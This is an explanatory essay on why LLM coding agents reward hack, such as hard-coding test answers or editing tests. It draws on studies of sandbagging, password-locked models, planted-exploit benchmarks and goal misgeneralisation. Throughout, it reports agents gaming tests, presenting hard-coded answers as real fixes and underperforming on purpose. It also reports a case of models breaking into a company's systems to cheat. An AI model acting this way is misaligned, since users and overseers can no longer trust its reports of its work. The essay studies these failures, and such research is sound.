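# Reward hacking by LLM agents: missing intelligence or a distinct failure?

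## What reward hacking is and the two explanations for it

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that the task's designer did not intend. For example, a user asks an AI system to fix a function that counts the days between two dates. The function gives wrong answers whenever the period includes 29 February, which causes three automated tests to fail. The system reads the code and tries two repairs, but the tests still fail after each one. It then adds a few lines at the top of the function that return the expected answer for each test's inputs, such as 2 for 28 February and 1 March 2024. Every test now passes, but the function still miscounts every other period that includes a leap day.

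Programmers call this special-casing. Anthropic documented it in its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which occasionally returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution. Sometimes the model edited the tests to match its code. It usually did this after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and it often left a comment marking the special case. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during training.

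The system in the example is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it open files, run commands, read the results and choose a next step. The tests are a proxy, a measure that stands in for what developers want when that is hard to measure directly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence. The grader is whatever assigns the score. Here it is a test program, but it can also be a second model or a person.

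Graders matter most in outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the grader scores the final result of each attempt, and an algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to check the steps, which saves work but also lets an agent score well by special-casing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true value of an output minus its proxy score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a real repair of the date function is worth 1 and scores 1, so its gap is 0. The special-cased function is worth roughly 0 and scores 1, so its gap is about −1. The user would much prefer the repair, but both get the same test score, and the training algorithm uses only that score. If special-casing is quicker to find, training will favour it.

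### Cheating in training and cheating afterwards

People use the term "reward hacking" for two different things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls the first "misspecified-reward exploitation", where a flawed reward used in training reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want. It calls the second "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. Because misspecified-reward exploitation happens during training, nobody can diagnose it without knowing what reward the model was trained on. Task gaming can show up in a single transcript of the agent's work.

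Exploiting a flawed reward in training and cheating on tasks often go together. An agent that scored well in training by special-casing tests may well special-case a user's tests later. But each can occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter because its grader favoured flattery has exploited a flawed reward without cheating on any task. Some people also speculate that training with sound rewards teaches a model to persist, and that this persistence leads it to cheat when it meets a task it cannot finish.

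This matters for the date function because the agent gets no reward when the user's tests pass. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the same point about METR's own evaluations. The model receives no reward for its score there, so its cheating is evidence of something it learned earlier. METR thinks the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar-looking tasks. That is a natural interpretation, but the persistence idea shows that it does not follow automatically. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise treats reward hacking in training and loopholes in evaluators' tests as separate problems.

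### From the boat race to language models

The best-known early case did not involve a language model. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough proxy for racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

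Whether that agent lacked intelligence depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame behaviour of this kind on the misspecified task, not on the learning algorithm. They add that finding such a loophole is a good sign if one only wants to know whether the algorithm can maximise a given score. But as METR points out, the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects on the screen represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not know that it was cheating.

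One remedy OpenAI suggested in 2016 was to train on many similar games, so that a system could infer a "common sense" reward that put finishing the race first. Language models have since learned much of that common sense from text. They can usually answer correctly when asked what a boat race is for, or whether a user with a leap-year bug would be happy with three hard-coded answers. But in outcome-based training the reward still comes from the grader, not from this knowledge, and the training does not by itself make the model act on its knowledge of what the user wants. So an explanation that clearly fit the boat needs a new argument when the agent is a language model.

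### The missing-intelligence explanation

The missing-intelligence explanation is that the coding agent cheats because it lacks some ability. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an August 2026 debate with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the models to a teenager who takes on work that no teenager can do and pretends to know what to do. Patel was unsure at first whether this was a failure of capability or of alignment (whether a system pursues what its developers and users want), but settled on capability.

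Perhaps the agent cannot do the task. It has looked for the leap-year error, failed to find it, and resorted to special-casing because it has no better option. Such an agent would fix an easier bug properly, and would fix this one if someone pointed to the faulty line. Anthropic's description of special-casing after repeated failures fits this explanation well. But inability does not explain why the agent doesn't report that it failed to find the error. Greenblatt made this point in reply to Patel, arguing that a well-aligned model would say that it was struggling and that it doubted its solution. Patel's teenager also bluffs, and the disagreement is over whether bluffing is just part of lacking the ability or a separate fault.

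The agent may also be a capable programmer but misunderstand what the user meant. Given three failing tests and the instruction "fix the bug," it concludes that its job is to make the tests pass. If asked whether the user would be satisfied, it would sincerely say yes. If told that the function must work for all dates, it would go back and fix it. Forgetting an instruction is a failure of the same kind. In one METR task that allowed only a small set of programming operations, models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule to raise their score or had forgotten it.

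More subtly, training may have taught the agent a surface cue instead of the concept. Rogero describes a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans but learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Such a cue is a spurious correlation, because it accompanied success in training but is not what success consists of. For text models, Wang and colleagues point to length and a deferential style, which can accompany high ratings without improving the answer.

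A coding agent with this fault would have no working notion of a fixed bug beyond passing tests. It would special-case easy bugs as readily as hard ones whenever that was quicker, and in a project with no tests it would have little to guide its work. How strongly the agent relies on passing tests may depend on success-state diversity, the variety of end states that training counted as success. If every success ended with the same few visible tests passing, then passing the tests always coincided with fixing the bug, and the agent had no occasion to learn the difference.

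The cue version is similar to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. A system can do this even if its understanding has no gaps. It may have the concept of a working function and use it fluently when asked, yet pursue something else when it acts.

### The distinct-failure explanation

The distinct-failure explanation holds that the agent understands both the task and what the user meant by it, but cheats because of what training has disposed it to pursue. METR's researchers state this view outright. They write that the models they tested can recognise that their behaviour goes against what users want, and disavow cheating when asked about it, and so seem "misaligned with the user's goals". An agent's disposition here is how likely it is to take a shortcut it has found, as opposed to whether it could find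 one.

If this is right, the agent with the date function knows that the function is still broken, and would say no if asked whether the user wanted special-casing. Clearer instructions might not stop it, because it already understood what the user wanted. This explanation also doesn't require the agent to be a brilliant programmer. Greenblatt thinks the misbehaviour is worst on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because on easy tasks the best way to score well is usually to do the work. So although failed attempts followed by a special case seem to suggest inability, one would also expect them from an agent that wants a high score and has run out of legitimate ways to get it.

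Such an agent could be pursuing different things, and its behaviour would depend on which. A reward-seeking agent adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It would special-case the tests if it expected only those three to run, but would write a proper repair, if it could, once it learned that a reviewer would read the code. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt speculates about a related trait, "apparent-success-seeking", in which the agent tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. That agent would tell the user that the bug was fixed and not mention the added lines.

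A learned reflex is simpler, a habit that was rewarded in training and persists whether or not it now serves any goal. In the debate with Patel, Greenblatt described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing as a tic that training had strongly reinforced, and contrasted it with the broader pursuit of high apparent scores in some later models. The code comments that Anthropic noticed fit a reflex better than an attempt to deceive, since an agent trying to hide a special case would be unlikely to label it. Researchers also look for signs of motive in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. An agent that plans there to fool the tests has at least represented them as separate from the job.

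### The ambiguity explanation

The ambiguity explanation is that the fault sometimes lies in the task. The instructions reasonably allowed what the agent did, and calling it cheating assumes a rule that nobody wrote down. If the user had asked only for the three tests to pass before a demonstration in ten minutes, special-casing would be a fair answer, particularly if a comment marked it. Tests can also conflict. If one test counts the final day of a period and another leaves it out, no consistent rule satisfies both, and an agent told to make everything pass has few options besides special cases. Conflicting tests are among the conditions under which Anthropic saw this behaviour.

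METR acknowledges that a model that says it would never cheat might still do so in an evaluation if it takes the task for a kind of game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. A model is most likely to read cybersecurity tasks this way, because they already ask for hacking. A badly written test can also fail a good solution. Anthropic's engineering advice on evaluating agents mentions a model that failed a test as written because it had found a better solution for the user. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a creative success such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts.

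An agent in this position neither lacks understanding nor is inclined to cheat. Its behaviour should change as soon as the instructions do, but so should the behaviour of an agent that misread a clear request. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether a competent human programmer would have understood from the same instructions that the user wanted a real repair. Most would have understood this from the first description of the leap-year bug.

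### Why the answer matters

If the missing-intelligence explanation is right, more capable models should cheat less without any special effort. They would be better at finding the leap-year error, seeing what the user wanted, and telling working code from code that only passes the tests. Patel expects something like this, and argues that a model better able to carry out a user's intention is therefore better aligned. If the distinct-failure explanation is right, greater capability won't necessarily reduce cheating and may increase it, because a stronger system can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020, before language-model agents existed in their present form, that a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one would stay closer to what the designer had in mind. Some exploits take a great deal of skill, as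 when OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

Even if models special-case only when they are stuck, the optimistic prediction may fail because people give more capable models harder work. A model may stop special-casing on today's bugs and start again on next year's harder ones, so the overall rate of cheating could hold steady while ability rises. For the prediction to come true, the model would also have to report when it is stuck.

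The causes also have different remedies. Ambiguity requires clearer tasks, missing intelligence requires more capable models, and a bad disposition requires changes to what training reinforces. Several causes can affect the same agent. The agent with the date function may have failed to find the error because it lacked the ability, then presented three hard-coded answers as a repair because of its disposition. Separating the two causes requires tests that vary one while holding the other fixed.

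## How inability and disposition could be separated in principle

OpenAI's researchers faced this problem with Codex, an early language model for writing code. They were looking for faults that would persist as models became more capable, so they had to distinguish good code that Codex could not write from good code that it could write but didn't. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) classes a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, is capable of outputting A, and is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

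By this test, the agent with the date function is misaligned if it could have written a real fix and can distinguish its user from a user who only needs three tests to pass for a demonstration.

To apply the test, the researchers gave Codex 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or contained subtle bugs such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, they concluded that it was capable of better code. They did not measure whether Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code, but assumed that a little extra training would teach it to detect the instruction.

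Codex was not reward hacking, because it was continuing text in the style of what came before and no grader was scoring it. But the same reasoning applies to an agent that special-cases tests, and so do its difficulties. One difficulty, which the researchers raised, is that buggy examples might confuse a model so badly that it cannot write good code after them. They thought this unlikely, because Codex had seen plenty of similar bugs in its training data. They also conceded in a footnote that their definition had "various problems and subtleties".

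Even the user's preference can be hard to establish, because someone who wants working code usually also wants it to be short, readable and finished today. A model that falls short on one of these may have done so to satisfy another. To call the output misaligned, one has to show that the model could have produced something the user would have liked better overall. That is easy for the date function, since almost nobody wants one that is right only for the dates in the tests. It is harder when the choice is between a quick patch and a slow rewrite that each have advantages.

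### Whether the agent could have done the task

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when someone tests it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float without support than at one resting on a surface, because they know that things fall. Their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

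Sometimes a failure persists after an obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who used sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak. Similarly, an agent's failure to repair the date function is little evidence that it can't, until someone has removed the obstacles that might be hiding its ability.

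Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that performance does not always reflect competence. A student who cheats on a test can pass without knowing the material, and a nervous student who knows it may fail. Similarly, a language model that gets a problem wrong when it must answer at once may get it right when it can write a longer chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic but still gave wrong answers because memorised answers from training interfered with it. So hard-coded answers in an agent's output do not show that it lacks a general solution.

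The wording of a prompt can also hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. On this definition, one successful reasonable prompt is enough to prove an ability, but a model can fail on any number of prompts and still have it, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

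They built models with this property. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Anyone without the password would have concluded that the model was weak. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many were used.

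In this experiment the researchers knew the model had the ability because they had hidden it themselves. With an ordinary model, success after fine-tuning could mean either that the model already had the ability or that fine-tuning taught it. One demonstration is very unlikely to teach a model to program, but a thousand leap-year repairs might well teach it to fix leap-year bugs. The Codex test accepts success after fine-tuning as proof of capability if the fine-tuning used much less data than the original training. Almost any fine-tuning meets this condition, because the original training used so much data.

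Separating inability from disposition requires deciding how often an agent must succeed to count as capable. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if its chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with p at 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. But if a user asks only once, the model will almost certainly fail, and it would be odd to blame that failure on its disposition.

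Repeated failure does not prove inability either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. So an agent could clear the 1 percent threshold and still fail to repair the date function in every attempt an evaluator observed.

All of this assumes that the agent is trying. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests language models with a method clinicians use to catch patients who pretend to have lost an ability. Someone who knows none of the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at chance, so a score well below chance requires knowing the right answers and avoiding them. The method failed on small models told to underperform, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Better prompting is not a reliable check either. In *Auditing Games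 for Sandbagging* (2025), on average, it helped models that were hiding an ability no more than it helped models that were not.

Comparing the agent's output with an honest report, rather than with a repair, avoids much of this difficulty. An agent that cannot find the leap-year error can still write "I could not find the error, and the function is still wrong," which most users would prefer to a special case presented as a fix. Current language models can write that sentence, so the capability condition is easy to meet. The remaining question is whether the agent knew that the user would want an honest report.

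### Whether the agent could tell what the user wanted

The obvious way to find out whether an agent understands what the user wants is to ask it whether the user would be happy with three hard-coded answers. One correct reply is little evidence, since an agent that guesses will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. A better test is to ask about many pairs of situations that differ only in what the user wants, such as a lasting repair in one and a throwaway demonstration in the other. If the agent understands the difference, its answers should change accordingly.

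An agent could pass that test and still have misunderstood the task while working. The user's instruction may have come forty commands before the agent adds the special case, and may no longer influence what it does by then. The Codex test checks only whether a model can tell the situations apart, so it would class this agent as misaligned when it had only forgotten the instruction. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent may use a fact about the user's wishes when it acts but be unable to report that fact when asked. Evidence about what the agent knew should therefore come, as far as possible, from the moment it took the shortcut.

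### How ability and disposition combine

Researchers who measure such tendencies call them propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. These propensities predicted differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. Cheating was not among the four, but a disposition to take shortcuts could affect scores in the same way.

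The following numbers are invented to show how ability and disposition combine. Let s be the chance that an agent finds an honest solution, f the chance that it finds an exploit if it looks for one, and t the chance that it takes an exploit it has found. For simplicity, suppose these chances are independent.

A last-resort agent tries to do the task honestly and looks for an exploit only when stuck. Its cheating rate is (1 − s) × f × t. If it solves half its tasks (s = 0.5), finds an exploit 60 percent of the time it looks (f = 0.6) and always takes it (t = 1), it cheats on 30 percent of tasks. An exploit-first agent looks for an exploit before doing anything else, so its cheating rate is f × t and does not depend on s. If it finds an exploit 60 percent of the time but takes only half of those it finds (t = 0.5), it also cheats on 30 percent of tasks.

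| Agent and task | s | f | t | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-resort agent, original task | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 30% |
| Exploit-first agent, original task | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Last-resort agent, easier task | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 6% |
| Exploit-first agent, easier task | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Stronger last-resort agent, original task | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Easier tasks separate the two agents. When s rises to 0.9, the last-resort agent gets stuck on only 10 percent of tasks and cheats on 6 percent of all tasks, while the exploit-first agent still cheats on 30 percent. The last row shows what can happen when developers replace the last-resort agent with a stronger model that has the same habits. The new model solves 70 percent of the original tasks honestly, but it is also better at finding exploits and finds one every time it gets stuck. It therefore cheats on the other 30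 percent, the same rate as the model it replaced.

So a single cheating rate cannot identify the cause. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly say in *EvalSafetyGap* that the mechanism behind a proxy failure cannot, in general, be identified from symptoms alone. Counting honest successes and admitted failures as well does not solve the problem. On the original task, the exploit-first agent cheats 30 percent of the time and works honestly the other 70 percent, succeeding in half of those cases, so it solves 35 percent, cheats on 30 percent and reports failure on 35 percent. A last-resort agent with s at 0.35, f at 0.6 and t at about 0.77 would produce the same three figures.

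Running the same task many times also does little to separate inability from disposition. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which is randomness. This distinguishes an agent that special-cases the tests every time from one that fails differently on each run. But an agent that special-cases only as a last resort will be just as consistent as one that never looks for the leap-year error, if it can never find the error and always sees how to special-case the tests.

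The formulas also support Greenblatt's reply to Patel, because inability alone never produces cheating. If t is 0, both agents have a cheating rate of 0, however small s is, and an agent that gets stuck reports its failure.

A high t alone does not establish the distinct-failure explanation. An agent would also take every exploit it found if it had misread the request or if its instructions allowed special-casing. The Codex test therefore also checks whether the model can tell what the user wants.

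### Interventions that would separate the causes

One approach is to compare many models and measure how much of the difference between them is explained by capability. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) did this for how well models kept to what the user wanted. Capability explained 43 percent of the differences between models on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39 percent on each, although on GDPVal this result fell just short of statistical significance. This suggests that capability and alignment are partly separate. But any two models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show what would happen if only one thing changed.

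An experiment on a single agent can separate inability from disposition by varying the difficulty of the task, the instructions, the agent's training, or what the agent believes about its grader.

Varying the difficulty is a useful test only if the exploit stays the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has harder versions of its tasks that require more honest work but offer the same exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions, but cheated on 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the harder ones. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and most of the models they tested also cheated more as the puzzles became harder. One would expect this of last-resort agents but also, as Greenblatt's point about easy tasks implies, of agents that take whichever route to a high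 score takes less work.

It also helps to measure s directly. Roth and colleagues measure each model's honest ability by its win rate in games where it does not cheat. This figure is too high for a last-resort agent, because it cheats only in games it would otherwise have lost. The last-resort agent in the illustration solves 50 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on 30 percent, so its success rate on the remaining tasks would be 50/70, or 71 percent. Running the same tasks with the exploit removed avoids this problem.

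To measure t, the experimenter can make the task impossible and put an exploit in plain view. Then s is 0 and f is 1, so both formulas reduce to t. In the illustration, the exploit-first agent would cheat half the time, and the last-resort agent, which seemed less prone to cheating on easy tasks, would cheat every time.

Changing the instructions tests whether misunderstanding or ambiguity causes cheating, because an agent that cheats for either reason should stop once the user rules out hard-coded answers. Roth and colleagues found that cheating fell as instructions became stricter but continued even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a rule about producing valid results reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, from a base rate above 50 percent. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated more with the rule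 than without it. Unclear instructions therefore cannot explain most of the cheating in *BAITBENCH*, unless the models failed to understand the rule or lost track of it. When an instruction does reduce cheating, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned what the user wanted, or it may have known already and now have a stronger reason to comply.

The experimenter can also keep the task the same and change what the agent believes about its grader, for instance by telling it that a reviewer will read the code. This should stop an agent that hacks to get reward, but not one that hacks by learned reflex. It is hard to change only this belief, because the agent may also infer from the mention of a reviewer that the user cares about the code and not just the tests.

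An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) has a similar complication. Some agents first worked on a problem whose record showed an accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. The agents may have learned from the accepted cheat that the grader was lax, but they also had an example to copy. The effect mostly disappeared when fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, and 39 percent of them cheated.

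Training is the one intervention that can show where a disposition came from. Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of the same model to fix bugs, but rewards one on tests it can pass by special-casing and the other on tests it cannot pass that way. If the two copies later fix equally many bugs on tasks with no exploit, but one special-cases more often when it can, a difference in honest ability cannot be the reason. Another experiment would vary success-state diversity to see whether low diversity leads to goal misgeneralisation. In either experiment, one copy might simply have become better at finding exploits. To check, the experimenter can point out the same exploit to both copies and see which uses it.

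## Training experiments on spurious correlation and narrow success

The best argument for the missing-intelligence explanation is that training may never have distinguished passing the tests from fixing the bug. An agent trained this way could special-case the date function because it never learned what a fixed bug is, without wanting to deceive the user or caring about the score.

The clearest experiments on this kind of learning used image classifiers and game-playing agents, which are much simpler than language models. Researchers could control exactly what was in the training data and then see what the systems learned from it.

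### Shortcut learning in image classifiers

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this family of errors and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

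People would classify these pictures by shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over position. Even counting white pixels would have worked, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call such errors a failure "to generalise in the intended direction" rather than a failure to learn. They treat reward hacking as another case of the same problem, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

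They also recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, which is never to credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would explain its behaviour. Researchers once thought rats were navigating a maze by the colour of its walls, but the rats were smelling the paint. Similarly, one shouldn't assume that an agent is scheming to get a high score if a habit of making tests pass would explain its behaviour. But the rule is only a starting assumption, and it carries less weight once there is direct evidence of what the agent understood.

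Rogero's example of the pneumonia classifier comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the scans from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from a network in Indiana. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

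Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on scans from both places reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Another network correctly identified the hospital system of Mount Sinai and NIH scans more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The hospital was a useful cue and easy to detect, but that does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used it. To find out, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from the training hospitals. When one rate was about ten times the other, the network did better on new scans from the training hospitals, but not on scans from Indiana. This is good evidence that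 the network used the hospital as a cue.

The network had probably learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals, so Geirhos and colleagues' statement that it made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all" seems too strong. All the Indiana scans came from one hospital system, so recognising the system could not help the network rank them, yet it still did far better than chance. The estimate of its performance is imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, and the network may have used other cues, such as the department that took the scan.

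### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same kind of error in agents. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

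*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at staying alive.

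Running to the end of a level could mean that the agent had learned to head for the wall or to move right. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so it had learned to move right. They also examined the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The reward was correct in every training level, but the critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different proxies for it.

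When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. The original agent's behaviour therefore reflects its training levels more than any limit on what such an agent can learn.

The share of training examples needed to break a spurious correlation varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The figure was similar for a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 percent was enough.

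They also proved a result that helps explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the goal differ in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α from its average score. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so suppose it stops at some agent within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, that agent could pursue the proxy everywhere. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 2 percent of mazes and training stops within 0.05 of the best average score, training could produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

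CoinRun differs from reward hacking in whether the failure is rewarded. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly by the standard used to train it, whereas an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores well. The CoinRun agent gets nothing when it misses the coin, but an agent that special-cases the date function passes every test. CoinRun therefore shows how an agent can acquire the wrong aim from a correct reward, but not what happens when the reward itself is wrong.

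### Success-state diversity

Success-state diversity is not a standard term. Langosco and colleagues write about the diversity of the training environment, but their experiment shows why a narrower term is useful. The agent trained on 100,000 levels with different terrain and enemies, and learned to cope with new terrain and enemies. But every successful run ended with the agent at the right-hand wall. A coding agent could likewise train on thousands of bugs in many programming languages and still have low success-state diversity if its successes all looked alike.

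Varying the end states helps only if it separates the goal from the proxy. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues put cheese at random positions within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, because heading for the corner brought it close to the cheese. Similarly, giving a coding agent 30 visible tests instead of three may help little if it can write a table of 30 answers. A hidden test on a date the agent has not seen would be more useful, because a special-cased function would fail it.

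An agent can also misgeneralise when its training did contain the information it needed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to collect apples in a simple game while monsters chased them. Shields protected against the monsters but earned no reward. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, but overvaluing shields had reduced its reward only slightly. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had encountered periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

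### Two causes in 1,000 coding tasks

Training can reward a wrong aim or merely fail to correct it, and an example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose two equally good programming agents train on 1,000 bugs and earn one point per task if the tests pass. One agent aims to fix the bug, while the other aims to make the visible tests pass by whatever route is quickest.

| Training tasks | Score for "fix the bug" | Score for "make the tests pass" |
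|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests always requires fixing the bug | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In 20 tasks, the fix is out of reach but special-casing works | 980 | 1,000 |
| In 20 tasks, the fix is within reach and hidden tests catch special-casing | 1,000 | 980 |

In the first row, the agents behave identically and get the same score, so the reward cannot favour either aim. The aim a model learns depends on what it already knew and on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage because they are often simpler than the goal or offer more frequent reward. A language model is in a better position than the CoinRun agent to learn the intended goal, because it has read a lot about what fixing a bug means before this training begins.

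In the second row, the agent that aims to fix the bug loses 20 points because it isn't capable enough, while the other agent gets those points by special-casing, so training favours making the tests pass. Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction when they separate underspecified feedback, which is correct but fits several goals, from incorrect feedback, which rewards something the designer did not want. The special-casing agent learned what the grader rewarded, so it would be odd to say that it failed to learn the right concept.

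If the losing agent wrote "I could not find the error" in each of the 20 tasks, its tests would still fail and it would still score 980. A grader that only runs tests gives an honest report the same zero as broken code or an empty file. So when an agent is stuck, training rewards admitting failure no more than failing silently, and rewards special-casing more than either.

Partial credit for honest reports of failure makes reporting the better option only if the grader catches enough special-casing. Suppose a working fix earns one point, a report earns r points, and the grader catches a fraction c of special-cased solutions and gives them zero. Special-casing then earns 1 − c on average, so reporting scores higher only if r is greater than 1 − c. If the grader catches 60 percent of special-cased solutions, r must be greater than 0.4. If it catches none, r must be greater than 1, and an agent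 would then earn more by reporting failure than by fixing the bug.

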